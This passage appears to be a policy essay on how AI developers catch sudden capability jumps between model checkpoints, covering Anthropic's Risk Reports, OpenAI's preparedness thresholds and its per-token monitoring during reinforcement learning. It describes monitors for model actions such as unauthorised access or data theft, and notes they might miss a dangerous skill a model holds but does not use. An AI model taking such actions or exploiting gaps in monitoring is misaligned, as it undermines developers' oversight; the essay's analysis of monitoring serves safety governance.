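Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. At 14 ECI points a year, ordinary progress between reports is 3.5 to 7 points, so a 3-point margin would run out before the next report even without a jump. Anthropic also analyses significantly more capable models when it releases them, but a model can become dangerous before its release.

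According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. To judge this for a new checkpoint, the company already has to know roughly how capable it is. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

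OpenAI commits to testing models before deployment, and under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may" also take place during development. The company treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or prompts could bring out more. It applies safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible response to uncertain measurements, but it can't protect against changes in the model after testing.

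OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold during development, OpenAI requires safeguards then, whether or not it plans to release the model. The rule only works if OpenAI finds out in time, so in practice it depends on tests during the run.

OpenAI watches its models' behaviour much more closely than it tests their capabilities. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. More powerful systems then investigate anything suspicious, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being flagged. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as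 much computing power as the activity it covers.

This monitoring could greatly reduce the harm from a sudden jump because it can raise an alarm before the next scheduled test. But it is meant to detect harmful actions such as unauthorised access or data theft, so it might miss a dangerous skill that a model has gained but not used.

In August 2026 OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Small runs can reveal problems with less compute, but they can miss skills that appear only in larger models, as some skills did in the PaLM family.

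### What outsiders can see

Public results mostly describe finished models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company to publishing its safety findings with each frontier release. These findings provide one data point per model for tracking changes between releases, but little information about changes between checkpoints.

DeepSeek's 2025 curve for R1-Zero is a partial exception. It shows many points from one reinforcement learning run, but it covers only a single mathematics contest and no dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute published cyberattack results for only two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 frontier model, which is too few to show whether the model improved gradually.

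A developer could make these comparisons much more informative without releasing any weights. It could publish scores from twenty or more checkpoints in one run, all tested with the same harness, and report the amount of training between them. The scores would need to cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and to include partial progress on difficult tasks. If several companies did this for every frontier run, including the uneventful ones, outsiders could count jumps between checkpoints instead of inferring them from releases.
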